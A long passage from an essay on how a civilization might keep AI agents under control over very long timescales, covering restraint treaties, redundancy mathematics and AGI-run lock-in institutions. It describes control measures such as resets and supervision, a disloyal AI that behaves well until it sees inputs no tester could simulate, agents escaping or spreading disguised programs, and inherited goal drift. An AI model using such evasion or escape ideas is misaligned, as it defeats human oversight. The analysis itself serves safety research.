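*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Dissidents and inventors have often been right when most people were wrong. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have opposed it. This is a good reason not to demand conformity about everything, but a weaker reason to let each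 faction decide for itself whether to release agents, because others can usually correct a dissident's mistake but may be unable to reverse a release.

The curse can also work in reverse when any member of a group can block something. Suppose a treaty banning agents takes effect only after all 1,000 factions ratify it. If each has a 99 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all do is about 4 in 100,000.

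Some people might release an AI because they think it can suffer or deserves to be free. In 1998 animal rights activists let about 6,000 mink out of a fur farm in southern England, although the animals were likely to kill local wildlife. Paying such people to keep a ban, or promising that no rival will get ahead, wouldn't address their reason for breaking it. Even if this belief were rare, a single faction that held it and had the means could release an AI.

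### The record of technological restraint

States and scientists have agreed to hold back from several technologies, and the breaches of those agreements give some idea of q and c.

The clearest success at containment involved CFC-11, an ozone-depleting chemical used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to end production worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019, about seven years after the breach began, global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. Monitoring stations eventually detected the breach because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, and the damage builds up slowly enough that there was time to respond.

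The Soviet Union concealed a much more dangerous breach for longer. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while secretly expanding a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The convention has no inspectors, and its members did little to contain the programme.

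Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions and negotiations have not reversed this. About 190 states have joined the treaty since 1970, and North Korea is the only one to have built a bomb after joining. This is a defection rate of roughly 1 percent per member per century, even though most members never had both the means and the wish to build a bomb.

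In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, against Chinese guidelines and a broad scientific consensus. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. The authorities stopped his work only after the twins were born, and a third edited child was born later. The authorities could respond this slowly because edited children don't multiply within weeks, whereas an escaped AI might.

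Tokugawa Japan held back the longest. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. After 1600 the Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking, and production fell. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave up guns, since farmers kept many to protect their crops. The policy lasted about 250 years, while Japan was largely closed to foreigners and at peace under one dominant government. It collapsed after American warships arrived in 1853. Even if everyone inside a country obeys a rule, N still includes any outsider who can get there.

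Only the CFC-11 and gene-editing breaches clearly ended because someone enforced the rule. These five cases give no reason to think that containment would fail only once in 14,000 times, but they are too few to measure a rate that low. The sample is also biased. It leaves out undiscovered breaches, which makes restraint look better than it is, and any breach that would have destroyed civilization, because nobody would be left to study it. On the other hand, dramatic violations attract more attention than compliance, and states might have tried much harder to stop these breaches if they had expected to lose control of the world forever.

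### How far AI had spread by 2026

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. The time these models take to match the best closed ones shows how quickly an ability spreads from a few companies to many factions.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an average lag of four months since January, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

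*How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. The true gap could be larger, because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Even so, an ability that only a few companies have can become available to thousands of groups within about a year.

Releasing the weights also makes containment harder. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that developers can never withdraw an open model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards and run private copies that no one can monitor. It estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, and treats that lag as time for defenders to prepare. Over millions of years, the lag would disappear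 once AI stopped improving, because every faction could eventually catch up. The number of dangerous factions would then depend on who could get the hardware and the designs.

Companies have also found it hard to hold back alone. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment in February. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it doesn't.

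The change was smaller than it may sound. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the previous version already had an escape clause in case competitors didn't adopt similar safeguards, and that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing protections. They still think dropping the pause makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic (2026) adds that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

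In November Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is less than half of Kimi's 93-day lag. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

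If each company's restraint depends on what the others do, their decisions aren't independent. Suppose ten companies each hold back only while all the others do, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of defecting for its own reasons. The chance that at least one defects in a given year is then almost 10 percent, and once one does, all ten race. Making restraint conditional can also help, because it gives a company that wants the others to hold back a reason to do so itself. But that works only if the companies can check what the others are doing.

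### Settling other stars

If a species spreads to other stars, the number of independent actors could grow enormously. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that with potentially hundreds of thousands of them, one will almost inevitably create a danger to the whole galaxy, such as self-replicating machines, unless there is an extremely widespread and effective system of government.

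Suppose there are 100,000 settlements, and each has a one in a million chance per century of releasing an agent that could spread everywhere. The chance of at least one release is 9.5 percent per century, and there would be about 1,000 releases in a million years. To have an even chance of keeping control that long, the settlements would need the chance of failing to contain each release to be no more than about 1 in 1,400.

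The number of settlements might also keep growing. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows eightfold each time their travel time doubles. Each settlement's risk would then have to fall to an eighth to keep the total risk from rising. This growth would slow once they reached the edges of the galaxy's thin disc and stop when they ran out of new stars to settle.

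Distance delays both detection and response. If a settlement 1,000 light-years away releases an agent, nobody at home can know for 1,000 years. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then need another 10,000 years to arrive, so the agent would have 11,000 years to prepare. Even at the nearest star, just over four light-years away, it would have about 46 years. Each settlement would therefore have to keep its own agents under control, or accept a dominant enforcer close enough to act in time.

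But the same distance protects the other settlements. If the agent sends out ships at a tenth of the speed of light as soon as it escapes, and people 1,000 light-years away can see the launch, they have 9,000 years of warning. If the ships travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to ten years.

Whether distance limits the harm therefore depends mainly on how fast the agent can spread. At 1 percent of the speed of light, it could reach only 10,000 light-years in a million years, a tenth of the way across the galaxy. Biological beings farther away could keep control throughout that time, and settlements might serve as backups for one another. At close to the speed of light, however, the agent could cross the galaxy in about 100,000 years.

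A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could put part of civilization permanently out of reach of a disaster. The expansion of the universe will also eventually isolate regions from one another, but the commenter estimates that this will take 100 to 150 billion years for our own group of galaxies, far too late to help a civilization through its first million years.

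Émile Torres has argued that space settlements would live in constant fear of one another, which could encourage the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this argument largely flawed and unpersuasive. Settlements around neighbouring stars might have little to fight over, and lower enmity would reduce the pressure to race. But it wouldn't stop a faction from releasing its AI out of honest disagreement or sympathy for the machines, and more isolated settlements would probably disagree more.

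An agent might also spread by radio, without sending any ships. It could transmit a program, perhaps disguised as a cure for a disease or a better design for a power station, and the signal would arrive at the speed of light with no warning. Distance protects a settlement from this attack only if its people refuse to run programs or build machines they don't understand.

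## Copies and error correction

A civilization with a thousand factions can lose control if any one of them fails, but a copied record is lost only if every copy fails. Copying can make some failures so rare that they hardly matter even over a billion years, but it makes other failures more likely.

### Why a few copies go a long way

Suppose a civilization keeps the text of its ban on AI agents in one archive, and each century fire, flood or neglect has a 1 percent chance of destroying it. The text then has almost no chance of lasting a million years. If there are two archives on different moons and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same century is 1 in 10,000, and the text has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. A third archive lowers the risk to 1 in a million per century and raises the text's chance of lasting that long to 99 percent. If each of N independent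 copies fails with probability μ in a given period, the chance that all of them fail in that period is μ^N.

These figures assume that somebody replaces each lost archive before the next century begins. At least one of the three archives then survives for 100 million years on average, compared with about 18,000 years without replacement, so nearly all of the benefit comes from replacing lost archives.

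An archive can also survive with the wrong text in it, because of a clerk's mistake or a forgery. Two archives that disagree don't tell readers which one is right, so they need at least three, and they go with the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the majority of three is wrong when at least two copies are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The table compares losing every copy with having a wrong majority, when each copy has a 1 percent chance of failing.

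| Copies | Chance that all are lost | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 2.9 million |

Voting only works if the copies are usually right. If each has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

Computers can hold such a vote on every bit they store. If each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, a plausible rate for ordinary memory chips, a single bit has only a 0.4 percent chance of going a billion years without a flip. But if the computer stores every bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value once a day, a whole petabyte (8 million billion bits) has a 99.99 percent chance of staying free of errors for a billion years. With three copies instead of five,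 about two million bits would go wrong in that time.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Errors are harder to control in a computer than in an archive, because a mistake in one step feeds into the next. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether engineers could build a reliable machine from parts that each make an error with some fixed probability on every operation. Running three machines and taking a vote isn't enough, because the part that counts the votes can fail too, and the final answer can't be more reliable than that part.

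Von Neumann's solution was to send each signal along a bundle of N wires instead of a single wire. If nearly all of them carry a pulse, the signal means yes, and if hardly any do, it means no. After each operation, the machine shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and replaces each group with its majority value. If 10 percent of the wires are wrong, one round of this leaves 2.8 percent wrong and a second leaves 0.2 percent, plus any new errors made by the parts that compute the majority. The shuffling is essential because wires that went wrong together would otherwise be grouped together, where they could form a majority.

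A bundle of wires gives a wrong or unclear signal only if many of the wires fail at once, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the bundle grows. Von Neumann analyzed a version whose parts fail in 0.5 percent of operations. By his formula, the chance of a malfunction per operation is about 3 percent with 1,000 wires per bundle, 3 in 10 billion with 10,000, and 1 in 10^18 with 20,000.

The cost of a longer computation follows directly. If the chance of a malfunction per operation is roughly e^(−cN) for some constant c, the chance of at least one in w operations is at most w × e^(−cN). To keep this below a target η (eta), the machine needs

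N ≥ (1/c) × ln(w/η)

So the redundancy grows only as the logarithm of the number of operations. By von Neumann's figures, a machine that performs ten times as many operations needs about 1,200 more wires per bundle. A machine that runs for a million years performs 10,000 times as many operations as one that runs for a century, but it needs fewer than 5,000 extra wires per bundle, on top of the roughly 20,000 he considered typical.

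*On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) proved that deciding whether a list of n digits contains an odd number of ones requires this logarithmic redundancy, so no method can do much better for every calculation. Changing any one digit changes the answer. If a digit reaches the machine along m wires, and each wire independently garbles it with probability δ, the chance that all m are wrong is δ^m. As n grows, it becomes more likely that at least one digit is wrong on all its wires, unless m grows as the logarithm of n. Many other calculations need only constant redundancy, however long they are.

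Redundancy also fails completely if the parts are too unreliable. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Evans and Pippenger found that the limit for two-input NAND gates, a common component, is an error rate of about 8.9 percent. Their result covers circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Above the limit, adding gates doesn't make such a circuit reliable.

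Storing data takes fewer resources than computing with it. Taylor showed in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) that a memory made of unreliable parts needs only a constant number of parts per bit, however many bits it holds (recounted in Gács, *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, 1986). Kuznetsov later extended the storage time until it grew exponentially with the size of the memory. These memories need fewer parts because their codes use shared check digits to protect many bits at once, instead of keeping separate copies of each bit.

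A memory of fixed size can't last forever. Gács notes that n unreliable cells can't hold even one bit for longer than a time exponential in n. But this means the memory only has to grow as the logarithm of the time it must last, so a civilization that can build an archive that stays reliable for a thousand years could also build one that lasts a million.

### How many copies it takes to last forever

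Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how fast the number of copies must grow for something to have a chance of surviving forever. If there are N(t) independent copies in period t, and each fails with probability μ, the chance is the infinite product

(1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

With a fixed number of copies, the chance of surviving each period is the same number below 1, so the chance of surviving all of them shrinks to zero. Three archives that each have a 1 percent risk of being lost per century will very probably last a million years, but have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion. Survival forever is possible only if the risks μ^N(t) add up to a finite total.

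Adding one copy each period is more than enough, since μ + μ² + μ³ + … is finite. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) gives the example of someone who starts with one hard drive, adds another each year and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing every year, the data has a 28.9 percent chance of lasting forever, and most of the risk is in the first year.

Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth can also be enough. Suppose N(t) is the logarithm of t to some base a, which means adding one copy each time the age of the collection is multiplied by a. The risk in period t is then

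μ^(log_a t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ)/ln(a)

The sum of t^(−b) over all periods is finite only when b is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/μ. If copies are less reliable, the owner has to add new ones sooner.

If each archive has a 1 percent risk per century, 1/μ is 100, so the civilization must add an archive before its age has grown a hundredfold. Suppose it starts with two archives and adds one each time its age grows tenfold, at 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. It will have six archives after a million years and nine after a billion, and the text has a 99.9 percent chance of lasting forever. If it starts with one archive and adds the second only after its age has grown a thousandfold, the text has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving until the second archive opens.

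### When copies fail together

These results all assume that the copies fail independently. Von Neumann called the same assumption about his parts unrealistic. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a case in which a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate, for example because they orbit the same unstable star. M copies then give a risk of μ^(1 + (1 − r)M), since the linked group counts as a single copy. If half the copies are linked, it takes eight to match five independent ones, and if 90 percent are linked, it takes 40. Linked copies therefore raise the number needed, but that number still has to grow only logarithmically.

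A common-mode failure, a single cause that defeats every copy at once, is much worse. Suppose a civilization keeps five copies of its most important records, each with a 0.1 percent chance of destruction on any given day, and always replaces a lost copy within a day. All five fail on the same day with a chance of 1 in 10^15. There are 365 billion days in a billion years, so the chance that the records survive is

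e^(−365 billion/10^15) ≈ 99.96 percent

If there is also a one in a million chance per century of an event that destroys all five copies together, the expected number of such events over a billion years, or ten million centuries, is 10. The chance of survival then falls from 99.96 percent to e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. This common-mode risk is about 27,000 times as large as the risk of five separate accidents on the same day. A sixth copy would make such a coincidence a thousand times rarer but would not noticeably improve the overall chance of survival.

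Over a million years, the same common-mode risk would add up to only about a 1 percent chance of losing every copy. But one in a million per century is very low for anything that could affect every copy. For example, if maintenance crews stopped replacing lost copies, all five would be gone in a little over six years on average. The calculation therefore assumes the civilization goes a billion years without a lapse of that length.

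Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks to dominate in practice. They divide these risks into those from outside, which more copies can't remove, and those from the copying system itself, such as a monitor that fails to detect a missing copy. A civilization can reduce the second kind by having several independent repair systems, and further systems to repair those, in a slowly growing tree. Gács tackled a similar problem in computing. Von Neumann had assumed that his machine's wiring never failed, so Gács designed a machine whose error-correcting organisation repairs itself as well as the data.

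Different designs are less likely to share a flaw, which is why the comet-watchers had a separately built machine check the orbit. But separate designers often make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In over a thousand of a million tests, at least two versions failed on the same input. This was far more often than if their errors had been unrelated, because different programmers found the same cases difficult. If the comet-watchers' machines had all learned from the same records, or had helped to design one another, their agreement would be even weaker evidence that they were right.

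### What error correction protects

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, partly because computers can store complex values and preserve them without error. Formation Research, a group that studies how harmful features of a society might become permanent, agrees that computers can do this. It contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's leaders, who tried to keep the same system through each succession but differed in personality, health and competence.

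Biological beings who want to stay in charge can store the text of their ban on agents perfectly, but they can't restore themselves from a backup. The assembly's commitment to the ban is in the minds of its members, and new members have to learn it. By contrast, an AI whose goals were in a separate file could have that file checked against five other copies every day for a billion years.

Error correction therefore preserves a rule's wording but doesn't make anyone obey it. An engineer could read a perfect copy of the ban, understand it and still connect a dam's gates to a machine. Officials could also weaken the ban by allowing exceptions, as theologians did with the Church's rules against moneylending. The archives would contain no errors, because people would have changed only how they apply the text.

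Error correction also can't prevent a decision from changing for reasons that the system has processed correctly. If the ban allows an exception when the assembly is convinced that an agent is safe, a persuasive argument could end the ban without a single bit flipping. Similarly, if three identical computers receive the same false report from a sensor, they will all reach the same wrong conclusion, and voting won't detect the mistake because it only catches differences between copies.

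Error correction is much more useful for the tool itself. If engineers regularly restored the comet-watchers' machine from a verified master copy, it couldn't drift from its original design. If the master copy had a flaw from the start, though, every restoration would reproduce that flaw. Formation Research suggests regular restarts for a different purpose, to stop a roughly human-level digital ruler from making its power permanent. It also suggests introducing errors into such a ruler, because perfect preservation would stabilise a terrible regime as well as a good one.

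### Backup and exposure

If there are too few copies of a powerful AI, they might all be destroyed. But somebody could also steal a copy or turn it into an agent, and a single misused copy may be enough for biological beings to lose control.

Suppose a civilization depends on its machines so heavily that losing all of them in one century would be fatal, perhaps because only they can plan comet deflections in time. Each machine has a chance μ per century of being destroyed and a chance b of being turned into an agent that escapes permanently. With N machines, the total risk is approximately

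μ^N + Nb

The second term is the weakest-link formula for small risks. The next table uses a 1 percent chance of destruction and a 1 in 100,000 chance of escape.

| Machines | Total risk per century | Chance of avoiding both disasters for a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2 in 10^44 |
| 2 | 0.012% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.0031% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.0040% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 22,000 |

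The best number of machines is three. The first two backups greatly reduce the risk that all the machines are destroyed, but each machine after the third increases the risk of escape by more than it reduces the risk of destruction. If the civilization could manage without its machines for a while, losing them all wouldn't end biological control. The risk of destruction would then drop out of the calculation, and the civilization should keep as few machines as it could.

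Nuclear forces face a similar conflict. Milan's blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage from *The Limits of Safety* saying that American leaders during the Cold War wanted weapons that would always be ready, but also no serious accidents and no unauthorised use. Hiding weapons in more places makes them harder for an enemy to destroy but also gives thieves more places to try. Arms Control Wonk (2009) raised this worry about reports that Pakistan might set up a second arsenal outside its normal depots.

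Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding security forces at American nuclear sites after September 11, 2001 could make the sites less secure. A guard knows the site and carries a weapon, so each new one is another person who could help a thief from inside. If each guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of a hundred does is about 1 percent. Guards may also pay less attention if they assume that somebody else is watching. Similarly, five officials who must all approve a machine's plan could check it less carefully than one official who was solely responsible.

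Cryptographers can partly resolve the conflict by splitting a secret key into five pieces, so that any three reconstruct it but two reveal nothing. Suppose a machine needs this key to start, and each piece has a 1 percent chance per century of being lost and a 1 percent chance of being stolen. The owners lose the key only if they lose at least three pieces, and a thief must steal at least three to get it. By the arithmetic of majority voting, each of these outcomes has about a 1 in 100,000 chance per century. If the owners kept five complete copies instead, they would almost never lose the key, but a thief would have a 4.9 percent chance per century of getting one.

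The holders would have to replace all the pieces every century and make the old ones useless, because otherwise a thief could collect them over thousands of years. Splitting the key also doesn't help if the holders all come to believe that the machine should be free, or if someone works out how to build another machine without the key.

### What to copy and what to keep few

Whether to copy something depends mainly on whether one copy's failure would spread to the rest. Suppose ten settlements each have a 1 percent chance per century of being destroyed by a local disaster. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 1 in 10^20. But if each also has a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of releasing an agent that can reach the others, the risk of losing everything is 1 in 10,000 per century. So settlements that are excellent backups against comets protect against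 AI only if they can keep an agent from spreading.

| What might be copied | What happens if one copy fails | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on agents and the reasons for it | Readers correct it from the others | Many copies, far apart |
| Off switches | A faulty one leaves the others working, or stops the machine needlessly | Many, of different designs |
| People who can check the machine's work | Others may notice what one misses | Several groups, trained separately |
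| Settlements | A local disaster stays local, but an escaped agent may not | More only if each can keep agents out |
| Running machines | One misused machine may be enough to lose control | As few as the civilization can manage with |
| Permission to act | One careless holder may give it away | Divided, so that several people must agree |
| Complete designs for agents | One thief can build an agent | None, or a single set with a divided key |

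Off switches should be copied too, because stopping a tool by mistake is usually harmless. If any one of ten switches can stop the machine, people can still stop it unless all ten fail, though they will sometimes shut it down for no good reason. The comet-watchers could tolerate needless shutdowns while their comet was eighty years away, but if it were eighty hours away, one might kill them, so they would want fewer people to have a switch.

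Knowledge of how agents work is the hardest case. Inspectors need some of it, and so would people recovering from a dark age. But the more detail an archive contains about recognising agents, the more it helps anyone trying to build one. A civilization could widely copy descriptions of the warning signs and leave out working designs, but over a million years somebody may be able to work out the missing designs.

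## Enforcement institutions built to last, and who controls them

Archives can preserve a ban on AI agents for a billion years, but somebody has to enforce it. Biological enforcers grow old, disagree and sometimes rebel. The strongest case that AI could take over their work is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build an institution that competently pursued almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The goal could be to honour a religion, keep decisions democratic or prevent the use of certain weapons. It could also be to stop anyone from building AI agents, although AI agents would then enforce the ban.

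### Why governments haven't lasted

Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government would have no neighbours to defeat it or weaken it by example. Foreign powers have ended many governments, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which fell after 12 years when Germany lost the war. Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier.

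Leaders also age and die. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) considers succession the key to how long a totalitarian state lasts. New leaders may not share the old ones' beliefs, especially if they have seen how people live in other countries. AI officials don't age, and copies can replace any that are destroyed in accidents, so nobody has to inherit their jobs.

New technology can change what people value. Farming favoured societies with hierarchies, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this source of change to disappear once people have invented everything important. It might disappear sooner if one coalition became so strong that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

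Rebellion is the remaining danger. A coup usually needs soldiers or police who take part or don't intervene, so a government whose army and police were loyal AI would have nobody left to mutiny. Rebels outside the government would face an overwhelmingly stronger opponent.

All this requires most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to create the institution and let it defend itself. Engineers also have to align its AI, so that it competently pursues the institution's goal and any failures are honest mistakes rather than sabotage. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the usual alignment problem, because human-level AI is enough and an institution that can ban competitors has time for slow and expensive safety methods. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and mostly leave open whether people will or should build one.

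The institution could start out secure for only a short time and extend that time in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 1 percent chance of failing, the government would have an 84 percent chance of getting through the 17 stages needed to last a million years.

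### Keeping AI officials loyal

Even loyal officials could change as they learn. An AI that enforces a ban has to keep learning about the world, and its goals may be no more separate from the rest of its thinking than a person's are. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions, some of which MacAskill restates as a plan for enforcing a constitution. Together they would work roughly like this:

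1. Engineers train an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it. They store copies of it in many places.
2. Copies of this AI run the police and the army, or direct other machines that do.
3. When a new kind of dilemma comes up, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original AI. It tells each of them the facts in a different order and lets them discuss the answer.
4. Engineers often reset ordinary AI officials to a state that they have already tested.
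5. Some officials need to remember years of work. Copies that know less about the work supervise them and block anything that looks catastrophic.
6. Testers put officials through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

MacAskill compares restarting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American Constitution means.

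Resets can keep nearly all AI officials loyal. Suppose an institution has a million of them, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming disloyal on any given day. Without resets, half would be disloyal after about 1,900 years. If engineers reset them all every night, only about one would be disloyal at a time, and the others could easily stop it. But this works only if officials become disloyal one by one. If the same argument persuaded all million of them one morning, resetting them that night might be too late.

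Testers can't simulate every situation. For example, nobody knows how to find the factors of certain enormous numbers, but anyone can check them by multiplication. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw such factors, knowing that no tester could have produced them. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the AI whenever it encounters something testers couldn't have simulated. An institution that still feared drift could keep its officials away from any argument that had caused trouble, or even halt philosophy and technological progress.

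To stay in power, the institution would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into space to found a rival civilization. In the extreme case, a separate AI could watch each person all the time. *AGI and Lock-in* roughly estimates that renting chips with about as much computing power as a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. If computing became 100 times cheaper, that would fall below $900. Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

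They consider their arguments about preserving information and defeating rivals solid. They are less sure that people can align AI and keep it aligned, though they know of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible. They are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stopped all progress. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

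These are judgments about what is possible, not estimates of a risk per century. To have an even chance of lasting a trillion years, an institution would need a constant risk of failure of no more than 7 in 100 billion per century, and no evidence about AI comes close to showing a risk that low.

### How today's agents drift

Experiments on existing AI agents support frequent resets. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that several models sometimes behaved unsafely when they could draw on memories of earlier tasks, but never did without those memories. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents became less safe soon after they started learning from experience, even though they had learned only from harmless tasks. None returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps they kept becoming less safe.

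Small losses also add up over generations of agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1 percent of safety per generation, too little for monitors to notice, leads to a 40 percent loss after 50 generations. Engineers would avoid this by going back to the original each time.

But a freshly reset official usually needs the records of the case it is taking over, and it could pick up its predecessor's bias from them. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI models run a simulated investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. All but the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, kept to their orders almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its orders. Several of them saw its record and continued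 in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that a model's drift from its goal levelled off in long conversations, and that reminding the model of the goal reduced it. An institution that decides by majority vote could tolerate a low, steady rate of error, provided its officials didn't all make the same mistakes.

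In the forum discussion *AGI and Lock-In*, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a mistake that all of a civilization's AIs might make. In his example, the civilization has permanently adopted the goal of creating as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new kind of mind that seems to produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but a flaw in reasoning that all the AIs share leads them to accept it, and they fill the world with minds that aren't happy. Fresh copies of the original AI would have the same flaw.

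Finnveden broadly agreed. He replied that a civilization could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions, and guessed that a competent one that cared about being right would probably succeed. Failing that, it could be "unreasonably conservative" and forbid its AIs from doing anything like philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted that a civilization could stop philosophy without stopping technology, because using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions. A ban on agents is a much simpler goal than happiness, but all its enforcers could still accept the same bad argument that some new machine doesn't count as an agent.

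Self-improvement would make drift harder to control. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI is bound to go wrong if it modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct. To have an even chance of making a billion changes without a failure, the AI would need a failure probability of no more than about 7 in 10 billion per change. Tomasik suspects that systems capable of unlimited learning are the hardest to prove anything about. An institution could avoid most of this risk by repeatedly restoring the same tested design, as long as it never needed a better one.

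### Competition, rot and aliens

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky admits that he has developed the idea of lock-in less than other parts of his case that this century may be the most important ever. He expects technology to be able to remove many causes of change, such as ageing, natural disasters and governments' inability to see what their people are doing. But he sees no particular reason why it would stop societies from attacking one another. Competition might end if the first country with advanced AI gained a lead worth centuries of research, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. He is far from confident that any of these will happen.

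Karnofsky also gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually. As with agents, a society that has rejected lock-in many times may be unable to undo it after accepting it once.

Robin Hanson is more sceptical, arguing in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that an immortal ruler needn't have stable values. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but in practice it decays. He also thinks central powers strong enough to limit competition between societies are likely to stop values from changing.

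*Will World Government Rot?* develops Hanson's point about decay. Programmers add features to large programs and adapt them to new hardware until the parts depend on one another so much that further changes become very expensive. Eventually they discard the program and write a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, and industries with very few firms innovate less. A world government might also decay like this, with no competitor ready to replace it. Hanson asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent this.

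This is a serious objection to a government that keeps adapting, but a weaker one to a government that freezes everything. The decay Hanson describes in software comes mostly from changes, so an institution that never changed its programs or hardware designs would avoid most of it and would have trouble only when the world changed around it.

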